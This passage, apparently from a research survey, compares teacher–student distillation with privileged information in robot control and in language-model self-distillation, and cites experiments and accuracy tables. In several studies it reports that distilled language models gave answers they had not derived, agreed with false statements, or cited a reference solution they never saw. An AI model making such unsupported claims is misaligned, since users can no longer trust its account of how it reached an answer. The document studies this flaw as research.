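A control experiment with one more round of distillation would separate the two explanations. DRIFT's finished policy could serve as the teacher, since it uses the same images, joint readings and network as the student. A new student would start from fresh weights, learn to copy DRIFT's actions by DAgger, and then be tested under the same altered conditions.

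In the example above, DRIFT had a success rate of 75% under the altered conditions and the ordinary student had 46%. If the new student reached 72%, 26 points of the 29-point gap would come from the privileged teacher and 3 from imitation. If it reached only 50%, imitation would account for most of the gap. The test should also measure how well the privileged teacher performs with heavier objects and more distant goals, because a student can inherit its teacher's failures. Both students should be trained in an equally wide range of situations.

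Nobody has reported this control for a camera-based robot trained the way DRIFT was. In small simulated tasks, students that shared their teacher's inputs did about as well as the teacher. For example, Mammadov and colleagues equalized the inputs in three tasks, and every student scored 1.00. These results support the explanation that the loss comes from missing information, but the tests did not change the conditions after training.

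*How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2025) varied the training situations while giving teachers and students the same inputs. In one task, a simulated arm reaches for a target. Its shoulder starts in one of a few positions around the target in training, and anywhere on a circle in the tests. Students trained with two, four or eight shoulder positions all scored between 1.16 and 1.17 in training, but 0.39, 0.78 and 1.11 respectively in new positions. The variety of training examples alone can therefore make an almost threefold difference in new situations. DRIFT's policy and the distilled students may also have trained in different ranges of situations, which could explain some of DRIFT's advantage.

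Their other task was to find a goal in a grid of four rooms. The teacher, trained on reward, scored 0.92 on familiar layouts and 0.74 on new ones. Weltevrede and colleagues then distilled it ten times, using attempts from varied starting points, and averaged the ten students' outputs. The combined policy did significantly better than the teacher on new layouts, using about 12% more simulated steps. This shows that a policy learned by imitation need not generalize worse than one learned from reward, at least in a grid world. Averaging ten networks probably helped, so the result doesn't show that a single student would outperform the teacher.

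The nearest tests on robots change the teacher's inputs without fully matching them to the student's. Jiang and colleagues kept their humanoid student's inputs fixed and gave the teacher additional privileged measurements. The student's success rose from 95.3% to 96.2% on one set of new motions and stayed at about 88% on another, where its average position error grew slightly. The extra privileged information made little difference in this task, perhaps because the student's joint history already contained most of the information it needed. Both teachers had privileged state, so the experiment doesn't test a teacher whose inputs match the student's.

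Some designers now try to give the teacher nearly the same information as the student. The walking teacher in *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) receives only quantities that the student can infer, on the grounds that a better-informed teacher would be stronger but harder to reproduce. The teacher uses a scan of ground heights and the student uses depth images, so their inputs are similar but not identical. The same is true of Singh and colleagues' depth teachers and two-camera students.

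### Errors that grow with the length of the task

Behavior cloning provides separate evidence because its errors can build up over a long task. When Song and colleagues lengthened attempts from 50 to 450 steps, cloned students controlling simulated bodies lost a growing share of the reward. In 2024, Foster and colleagues had found hardly any such growth with students that could represent the demonstrator's policy exactly. If a shortage of examples were the main cause, the growth should have appeared in both studies. The more likely cause is that the student can't represent the policy of a teacher that sees the true state.

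This favors the information explanation, though the two studies compared had different set-ups. A more direct test would clone a privileged teacher and a matched one on the same bodies, with the same number of examples, and compare how the errors grow. The result is also stronger evidence about cloning than about DRIFT, whose distilled students used DAgger.

### Language models whose teacher has the answer

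Language models allow a cleaner measurement, although no simulator is involved. In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model as the student but has a worked solution in its prompt. This privileged information is text, so researchers can remove or replace it without changing the network.

Hossain and colleagues did so in September 2026 in the experiment where a model continues from partway through a failed attempt. The table shows the share of continuations that reached the correct answer for models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters.

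| Extra text in the prompt | 1.7B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| Worked solution | 77% | 67% |
| Final answer only | 61% | 59% |
| Solution to a different problem | 32% | 37% |
| Empty space for a solution | 37% | 41% |
| None (the student) | 37% | 50% |

Giving the teacher an unrelated solution did not help, so its advantage came from the content of the right solution, not from the longer prompt. Much of that advantage came from just having the answer, which the student cannot have at deployment.

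Distillation then made the student less certain. As the smaller model trained, the average entropy of its probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word) rose from 0.40 to 0.70. Its top choice matched the teacher's for 93.2% of tokens early in training but 88.8% late in training, even though it was learning to match the teacher. Averaging over solutions the student cannot see would produce this kind of uncertainty.

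Hossain and colleagues also name a competing cause. Their loss caps the contribution of each possible token, and they proved that the teacher no longer raises the probability of a capped token. At their setting, the cap removed more than 90% of the positive part of the loss. Evidence on uncertainty from other experiments is also mixed. *DOPD* (2026) reports that the same kind of mismatch led to a collapse in entropy late in training, so a rise in uncertainty does not reliably indicate missing information.

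Accuracy gives better evidence. Ordinary self-distillation raised the average score on competition mathematics by 3.05 points for the 1.7B model but by only 0.14 for an 8B model. Hossain and colleagues then applied the same loss almost only to attempts that had ended correctly, where a solution adds little to what the student can already do. The gains were 3.64 and 3.19 points, respectively. Imitation therefore worked well where the teacher's extra information mattered least. However, most of the discarded attempts had run out of space before reaching any answer, so practice on completed solutions may itself have helped.

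*DAPD* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the missing control by keeping the informed teacher and also giving the student a complete solution attempt during training. With ordinary self-distillation, average accuracy across five model sizes fell from 59.6% to 53.2%, and the models increasingly gave answers they had not derived. Matching the information reduced these unsupported claims by 45% late in training and raised accuracy by 6.2 points over ordinary self-distillation. This roughly cancels the fall, so matching seems to have prevented harm without teaching the models much. The match was still incomplete, because the student had to work without the extra text after training.

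Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Absolute Imitation*, limited the teacher instead. Students of a fully informed teacher sometimes referred to a "reference solution" that was not in their prompt. Zhang started from the probabilities of a teacher given only the first half of the solution, then added a fraction of the change that the second half made to them. Training on this target beat imitating the fully informed teacher by 2.3 points on average. Part of the improvement may come from better targets, because the fully informed teacher was unreliable on problems with long solutions.

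A study with images tests whether supplying the missing information is enough. In *Look Before You LEAP* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the teacher receives an enlarged crop of the relevant part of a picture, while the student receives the whole picture. The student can get the same view with a zoom tool, which the teacher never needs. The original model used the tool on every question, while four kinds of distilled student used it on 7% to 59% of them. The students also agreed with false statements about pictures 14 to 28 percentage points more often than the original model did.

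The distilled students scored 1 to 3 points lower when Dai and colleagues forced them to zoom, although zooming helped the original model. Dai and colleagues then trained a student with rewards for choosing the right region and for zooming when its direct answers tended to fail. On one benchmark, it scored 69.6% with the views it chose and 69.5% when given the correct region. It still agreed with false statements 10 points more often than the original model did, but its answers had also come from imitating a teacher with a better view. For a robot, the equivalent of forced zooming would be adding a sensor after distillation. The student would probably have to train with the new readings before they helped.
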